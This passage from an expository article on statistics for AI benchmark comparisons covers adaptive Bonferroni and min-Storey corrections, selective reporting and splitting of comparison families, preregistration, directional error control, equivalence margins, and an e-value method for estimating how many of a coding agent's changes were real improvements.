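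To check their method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The average error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 after their correction. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks were sampled, and they note that selective reporting can also add bias.

In a comparison with a baseline, the direction of this bias depends on which model was chosen after seeing the results. Developers who report a new model because it topped the table overstate its lead over the baseline. If they instead fix the new model first and then pick the highest-scoring rival as the baseline, they understate that lead, which is the safe error when claiming that the new model is better.

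### Choosing λ after seeing the p-values

Even with a complete set of valid p-values, an analyst can also introduce selection by trying several cut-offs and keeping the smallest plug-in estimate. Each estimate is sometimes too low by chance, and the smallest is the most likely to be. With 20 independent true nulls and p-values near zero for all the real differences, taking the smaller of the estimates at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8 raises the FWER to about 5.6% (computed). Trying more cut-offs can only raise it further.

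The min-Storey estimate of Gao and Roquain allows this search but corrects for it. For the number of true nulls, it works as follows:

1. For every λ from 0 up to a limit fixed in advance, count the p-values at or above λ, treat a count of zero as one, and divide by 1 − λ.
2. Take the smallest result.
3. Multiply it by a factor C of at least 1, calculated by simulation from the size of the family and the settings.
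4. If the product is below a floor fixed in advance, such as half the family, use the floor instead.

The factor C corrects for the average effect of taking the minimum. Gao and Roquain prove that BH with this estimate controls the FDR when the p-values are independent. A result for the FWER, which they do not state, follows from the steps of their proof if the true nulls are independent.

As with a fixed λ, raising a p-value never lowers the estimate, so we can again choose a true null and set its p-value and those of all the false nulls to zero. Call the resulting estimate M. Since M depends only on the p-values of the other true nulls, the chance of rejecting the chosen null is at most α times the average of 1/M. If m0 is at or above the floor, the choice of C keeps that average to at most 1/m0, and summing over the m0 true nulls gives an FWER of at most α. If m0 is below the floor, the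 estimate is never less than m0, and the union bound gives the same result.

The guarantee is therefore available, but it makes the correction considerably stricter in a small family. Gao and Roquain show that C approaches 1 as the family grows. With the settings from their experiments (a limit of 0.8 and a floor of half the family), C is at least 1.47 for 40 comparisons (computed). In the invented family, the smallest value in step 2 is 22.9, so the final estimate is at least 33.7. At most 9 comparisons then pass, compared with 12 for a fixed λ = 0.5 and 10 for Holm.

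Even in larger families, the min-Storey estimate can gain little over a sensible fixed cut-off λ, and it mainly protects against a poor choice of λ. In an example with 1,000 p-values, half from true nulls, plug-in BH rejected an average of 107.6 hypotheses with the min-Storey estimate, 106.8 with λ = 0.5 and 101.2 with λ = 0.8.

### Which comparisons belong in the family

The family should contain every comparison that could have led to a claim, whether or not it appears in the report. For one model and one baseline, that means every benchmark the developer ran. If the developer also tried five prompts on each benchmark and would have reported whichever worked best, the family has 200 comparisons. Multiplying the best p-value on each benchmark by five, as above, accounts for all 200 without assuming the five prompts are independent.

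Choosing the family of comparisons is harder with several models. A developer who compares four new models with one baseline and will announce any win needs a family that covers all four. That family has block dependence, which the ordinary proof for adaptive Bonferroni does not cover. Giving each model its own family restores independence within each family if the benchmarks are separate, but the chance of a false claim somewhere in the report can then approach 20%.

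Splitting a family after seeing the results is as harmful as omitting some of the results. In the invented family, the developer could move the twelve benchmarks with p-values above 0.5 to a second table and correct each table separately. The first table would then have an estimate of 2 true nulls and 15 rejections, even though the report would contain all 40 results. Splitting by subject, such as coding and mathematics, is legitimate only if the developer decided to do so before seeing the results.

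A reader who suspects that comparisons were omitted can calculate how many omissions would leave a claim significant, much as Yang and Chen do for hidden variants. A p-value of 0.001 passes Bonferroni in a family of up to 50 comparisons, so in the invented family it would still pass with 10 unreported comparisons added. Under adaptive Bonferroni, it would still pass with 12 added, if all had p-values above 0.5. The p-value of 0.0019 would fail with one such comparison added, because the estimate of true nulls would rise from 26 to 28 and the threshold would fall to 0.0018 (all computed).

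### Preregistration and complete release

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan before the results exist. For adaptive Bonferroni, the plan must specify the model version, baseline, benchmarks, prompts, rules for excluding items, direction of the tests, α and λ. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require such plans.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) responds to the objection that AI experiments are so cheap that a developer can run them first and preregister them afterwards. It argues that cheap repetition makes a commitment more necessary, and that a public record makes deception riskier and easier to detect. It also argues that preregistration wouldn't prevent unexpected discoveries, because researchers may still explore if they label the results as exploratory.

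If researchers register a test on a model that does not yet exist, they cannot run the experiment first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models and registered a full protocol on March 25, 2026, fixing the datasets, configurations and exclusion rules. It then ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards, and follow-up tests on five later models. This method suits outside evaluators better than developers, who usually see benchmark scores throughout a model's development. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to test on new items that nobody used while building or choosing the model.

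Publishing every result fixes omissions even without a plan made in advance. With all 40 p-values, a reader can count those above λ and apply a correction to the whole family. To correct for the choice among variants, the reader also needs the rejected variants' scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every submitted variant's score and limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards request the number of candidates and a record of how the provider fixed the set before seeing benchmark results. If all candidates' item scores are public, max-T can account directly for the similarity between candidates.

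Material released afterward cannot show that λ or the division into families was chosen before the results were seen, so both choices need a dated record or a fixed convention such as λ = 0.5. It also does not account for variants that a developer created in response to benchmark scores. Yang and Chen's guarantee requires a fixed set of candidates, and when each new variant depends on the last one's score, only new benchmark items can distinguish improvement from luck.

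## Whether the gain is worth the noise in the estimate

Adaptive Bonferroni controls the FWER if the true nulls' p-values are valid and independent and nobody has selected the comparisons. Even then, an analyst has to decide whether the extra differences it finds, compared with Holm, justify relying on an estimate.

### The saving in test items

With 40 comparisons, Bonferroni requires a two-sided z-score of 3.23. If the analyst knows that 20 of the comparisons are true nulls, dividing α by 20 lowers the requirement to 3.02. Because the expected z-score of a real difference grows with the square root of the number of items, reaching 50% power then takes about 12% fewer items. With 10 true nulls, the required z-score is 2.81 and the reduction is about 24% (all figures computed).

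Adaptive Bonferroni achieves most of this saving because its estimate averages only slightly more than m0. Holm saves less but does not require independence. At 50% power, about half of the real differences pass, so if 20 differences are real, Holm's divisor falls from 40 to about 30. The table gives the approximate saving over plain Bonferroni when all the real differences have the same expected z-score. The approximation sets the numbers of rejections and p-values above 0.5 to their averages.

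| True nulls among 40 | Known m0 | Adaptive, λ = 0.5 | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 20 | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 24% | 20% | 8% |

Most evaluators use benchmarks of a fixed size, so an adaptive correction gives them more power rather than letting them use fewer items. In Miller's setting of 969 items and a 3-point gap, Bonferroni for 40 comparisons gives 34% power. Knowing that only 20 of the 40 nulls are true would raise it to 41%, and knowing that only 10 are true, to 50% (computed).

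Knowing m0 saves a smaller share of the items in larger families. With 4,000 comparisons, half of them true nulls, it saves only about 7% (computed). Gontscharuk adds that in very large families any FWER procedure often has so little power that the plug-in estimate hardly matters.

### Power with an estimated m0

Gontscharuk calculated the power of adaptive Bonferroni for 50 independent one-sided tests with λ = 0.5. The "known m0" columns use the corresponding formula for the oracle test.

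| Expected z-score of a real difference | Bonferroni | Adaptive, 30 true nulls | Known m0 = 30 | Adaptive, 10 true nulls | Known m0 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 25.2% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Estimating m0 rather than knowing it lowers power by at most three percentage points here. The gain over Bonferroni depends much more on how many nulls are true. At an expected z-score of 3, adaptive Bonferroni finds about one more of the 20 real differences when 30 nulls are true, and about seven more of the 40 when 10 are true.

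Gontscharuk's simulations of dependent tests add Holm to the comparison. In the runs with blocks of four tests and a correlation of 0.1, half of the 100 nulls were true. With 10 observations per comparison, Bonferroni found 10.3% of the real differences, Holm 10.7% and adaptive Bonferroni 15.6%. With 20 observations, the figures were 61.3%, 66.7% and 70.3%. Holm lowers its divisor only after rejecting a null, so it gains almost nothing over Bonferroni when power is low and gets closer to adaptive Bonferroni as power rises.

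When almost every null is true, Holm and adaptive Bonferroni gain practically no power over Bonferroni. In the simulation of 50 tests with a shared noise estimate, power with 48 true nulls was 29.0% for Bonferroni, 29.1% for Holm and 29.2% for adaptive Bonferroni. With 49 true nulls, adaptive Bonferroni had the lowest power of the three, at 29.0%, but the difference was too small to matter.

Gontscharuk also gives a single simulated family of 40 tests, with 18 true nulls and real effects of random size, some of them very small. The plug-in estimate of the number of true nulls was 28, well above 18, but adaptive Bonferroni still rejected 4 hypotheses, compared with 2 for Bonferroni and 5 for the oracle test.

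An analyst who already assumes independence can gain a little more by using the Šidák form of the threshold, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/estimate). Gontscharuk proves that this form also controls the FWER when λ is at least α. At α = 0.05, it raises the threshold by about 2.6%, which would not change the 12 rejections in the invented family (computed).

### How much the estimate varies

If the true nulls are independent and the false nulls have p-values far below λ, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(m0λ/(1 − λ)), which is 5 when m0 = 25 and λ = 0.5. Dependence can make the standard deviation much larger.

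A standard deviation of 5 in the estimate has little effect on the required z-score. The estimate averages 27 in this case, and one standard deviation either way gives a divisor of 22 or 32. The corresponding z-scores are 3.05 and 3.16 (computed). Estimating m0 reduces power only slightly on average because this difference of 0.11 is small compared with the standard deviation of 1 that each comparison's own z-score has from chance in the choice of items.

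The variation matters more for individual results near the threshold, because a small change in an unrelated benchmark's p-value can reverse them. In the invented family, one benchmark has a p-value of 0.48, just below the cut-off. If it had been 0.51, the estimate would have risen from 26 to 28 and the threshold would have fallen to 0.00179. The comparisons with p-values of 0.0018 and 0.0019 would then have failed, leaving the same 10 rejections as Holm and removing the adaptive method's whole advantage in this family.

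This does not invalidate the two extra findings, because the FWER guarantee already allows for the randomness of the estimate. But they are less secure than the ten that Holm also finds.

### When the estimate exceeds the number of comparisons

Adaptive Bonferroni is stricter than plain Bonferroni when its estimate is larger than m, which happens when

W > m(1 − λ) − 1.

For 40 comparisons and λ = 0.5, the adaptive and ordinary Bonferroni thresholds are equal when exactly 19 p-values are above 0.5. When 20 or more are, the adaptive threshold is lower. If no real difference has a p-value above 0.5, the computed probability of 20 or more is 0.56 when all 40 nulls are true, about 0.25 when 35 are true, and about 0.05 when 30 are true.

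The loss in those cases is small. Even an estimate of 50 true nulls raises the required z-score only from 3.23 to 3.29 (computed). But the method also gains little when most nulls are true, and Gontscharuk advises against it if the analyst already knows that the proportion of true nulls is large. Comparing a model with a lightly compressed copy of it might be such a case.

Capping the estimate at m would avoid this loss, but it is a different procedure with a higher error rate, as the example with three true nulls showed. With 40 independent true nulls, the FWER is about 5.2% with the cap and 4.9% without it (computed).

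The excess is small here, but the existing proof does not bound it, so a capped procedure would need its own proof. Switching to plain Bonferroni after seeing an estimate above 40 is equivalent to applying the cap, so the analyst has to choose between the methods before seeing the p-values.

### If no two models are exactly equal

Two different models almost certainly differ at least slightly in accuracy on any large population of questions. Strictly speaking, m0 is then zero, so no claim of a difference can be false, and a procedure that declares every difference real has an FWER of zero. *Adaptive procedures for directional false discovery rate control* (Leung and Tran, 2022) traces this objection to the statisticians John Tukey, Andrew Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx. On this view, a test should establish which model is better, or make no claim if the evidence is too weak.

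The plug-in estimate does not fall to zero in this situation, because a tiny difference can produce nearly the same p-values as no difference. Suppose two models disagree on 15% of items, their true accuracies differ by half a percentage point, and the tests are two-sided with λ = 0.5. On a benchmark of 500 items, the expected z-score is only 0.29, and the comparison adds 0.96 to the estimate on average, compared with 1 for an exact tie. On 50,000 items, the same gap would add about 0.03. The estimate is therefore roughly the number of benchmarks that are too small to show a difference between the models.

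This is useful because those are the benchmarks on which a claim may have the wrong direction. If the new model is very slightly worse, noise will put it ahead nearly half the time, and an extreme result could lead to a false claim that it is better. An analyst who took m0 = 0 literally would apply no correction and make more of these false claims.

Leung and Tran prove that BH with the plug-in estimate and a fixed λ controls the expected share of claims that have the wrong direction or concern an exact tie. All the z-scores must be independent, with a null distribution symmetric around zero. Larger z-scores must also become relatively more likely as the true effect grows, which holds for normal z-scores. A similar result for the FWER, which they do not state, follows from one of their lemmas and the earlier proof for adaptive Bonferroni:

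1. Fix the sign of every z-score, and let only the sizes vary. The comparisons remain independent.
2. Consider the comparisons whose sign is wrong, together with any exact ties. Their p-values are still valid, by the lemma.
3. These comparisons now take the place of the true nulls in the earlier proof, so the chance of rejecting any of them is at most α.
4. This holds for every pattern of signs, so it also holds overall.

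Adaptive Bonferroni therefore limits the probability of any wrong-direction claim to α, even if there are no exact ties. If 20 of the 40 comparisons are near-ties and the rest are large differences, the probability is about 2.5% (computed), because about half of the extreme results among near-ties have the correct sign. This guarantee requires independence among all the comparisons, whereas the original required it only among the true nulls.

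Someone certain that there are no exact ties could go further and run plain Bonferroni at 10%, because only one tail of a two-sided test can produce a wrong-direction claim. A procedure by Guo and Romano applies the same idea to the FDR. In simulations by Leung and Tran with 1,000 effects and a target of 10%, that procedure's error rate exceeded the target when half or more of the effects were exactly zero. The plug-in procedure with λ = 0.5 stayed within the target throughout, and its power advantage over ordinary BH became substantial as the share of exact zeros fell toward zero. Choosing λ from the data gave slightly more power, but the error rate slightly exceeded the target in some settings.

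### Asking for a minimum difference

A one-sided null, "the new model is no better than the baseline", also doesn't require exact equality. It is true when the new model is slightly worse, so claiming that the model is better is an ordinary false rejection. However, as explained earlier, clear losses have p-values near 1 and raise the plug-in estimate.

Even a correct claim about direction may matter little if the gap is tiny. *Time for a change* (2016) addresses this with a region of practical equivalence, treating two classifiers as practically equivalent if their average accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. It calculates a probability distribution for the true gap and reports how much of it lies inside that region and how much on either side. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses such a region and argues that it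 gives a realistic null hypothesis that the data can support, whereas an ordinary test can only fail to reject equality.

Supporting a claim that two models are equivalent takes many items, however. If the models disagree on 15% of items, then even with an observed gap of zero, it takes at least about 5,800 items to reach a 95% probability that the true gap is within one percentage point, assuming a flat prior.

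An analyst can include the same margin in a p-value by subtracting the margin from the observed gap before dividing by the standard error. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the model led by 3 points with a standard error of 1.2. The one-sided p-value is about 0.007 when testing for any improvement, but about 0.05 when testing for an improvement of more than one point (computed). A p-value of 0.05 would not be significant after any correction for 40 comparisons.

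A margin also weakens the adaptive method. If the margin equals one standard error and the models are exactly tied, the p-value is above 0.5 with probability 0.84, so each tie adds 1.68 to the estimate on average, compared with 1 without a margin. Twenty ties would give an average estimate of about 36 instead of 22, even if every other p-value were near zero (computed). That removes most of the gain over plain Bonferroni. Holm is then a better default, unless the analyst uses the randomised p-values described earlier.

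### The null proportion as a measure of agent quality

For a benchmark table, the null proportion is only used to set the threshold. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, make it the quantity of interest. They consider agents whose actions have no answer key, such as a coding agent that changes a website to increase user engagement. An experiment gives noisy evidence on whether each change helped, but nobody observes the true effect. They define the agent's quality as a weighted sum of its correct decisions, for example the share of its changes that were real improvements. If the null hypothesis for each change is that it was a real improvement, this share is the null proportion.

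Ordinary p-values suit this problem poorly because the agent chooses each change after seeing earlier results, the experiments may stop early, and the number of changes is not fixed in advance. Cho and colleagues therefore use e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large value counts against the hypothesis. Under suitable conditions, analysts can multiply e-values as data arrive and stop when they like. For each change, they compute two sequences of e-values, one to test the hypothesis that the change was correct and one to test that it was not.

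Cho and colleagues' estimate can be compared with the plug-in estimate in a simplified case, with a fixed number of changes and one e-value e against the correctness of each. Converting e to a p-value gives 1/e, or 1 if e is below 1. With λ = 0.5 and no added one, the plug-in method counts 2 for every change with e of at most 2, and nothing for the others. Cho and colleagues instead count 2 − e, or zero if that is negative. A correct change contributes at least 1 on average, so the total is on average at least the number of correct changes. This total is never larger than the plug-in total, and it uses the size of the evidence as well as which side of the cut-off it falls on.

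The comparison is with p-values made from e-values, which are usually larger than p-values calculated directly from the data, so it does not show that the new method would beat the plug-in estimate on an ordinary benchmark table. The new estimate also cannot simply replace the old one in adaptive Bonferroni, because its guarantee concerns the average of the estimate, while the FWER proof needs a bound on the average of the estimate's reciprocal.

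Agents also create a dependence that does not arise in a fixed list of benchmarks, because noise can change which hypotheses are true. In one example, noise makes an agent's good change look harmful, and the agent responds with a "fix" that does harm. Cho and colleagues show that a confidence set designed for fixed hypotheses can then miss the true number of correct changes 14.5% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 10%. Their own construction, which applies the same weights to the evidence for every possible pattern of correct and incorrect changes, misses 4.5% of the time in the same example.

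The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model spent 50 sessions proposing changes to speed up the Python library NetworkX. The researchers timed the code before and after each change on randomly generated graphs, using up to 150 pairs of runs. A change counted as correct if it reduced the average runtime by at least a chosen percentage. With a 5% minimum, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct changes was about 0.15 for Opus, and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 0.11. For both models, the 90% confidence sets excluded zero even with a 10% minimum.

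The gap between 0.15 and 0.11 suggests that Opus made more useful changes, but it does not show that the difference is statistically significant. Those two bounds are correct on average and have no stated confidence level. The confidence sets have one, but each covers one model at one minimum speed-up. A reader who searches the whole range for the minimum speed-up at which the models differ most is again making many comparisons without a correction.
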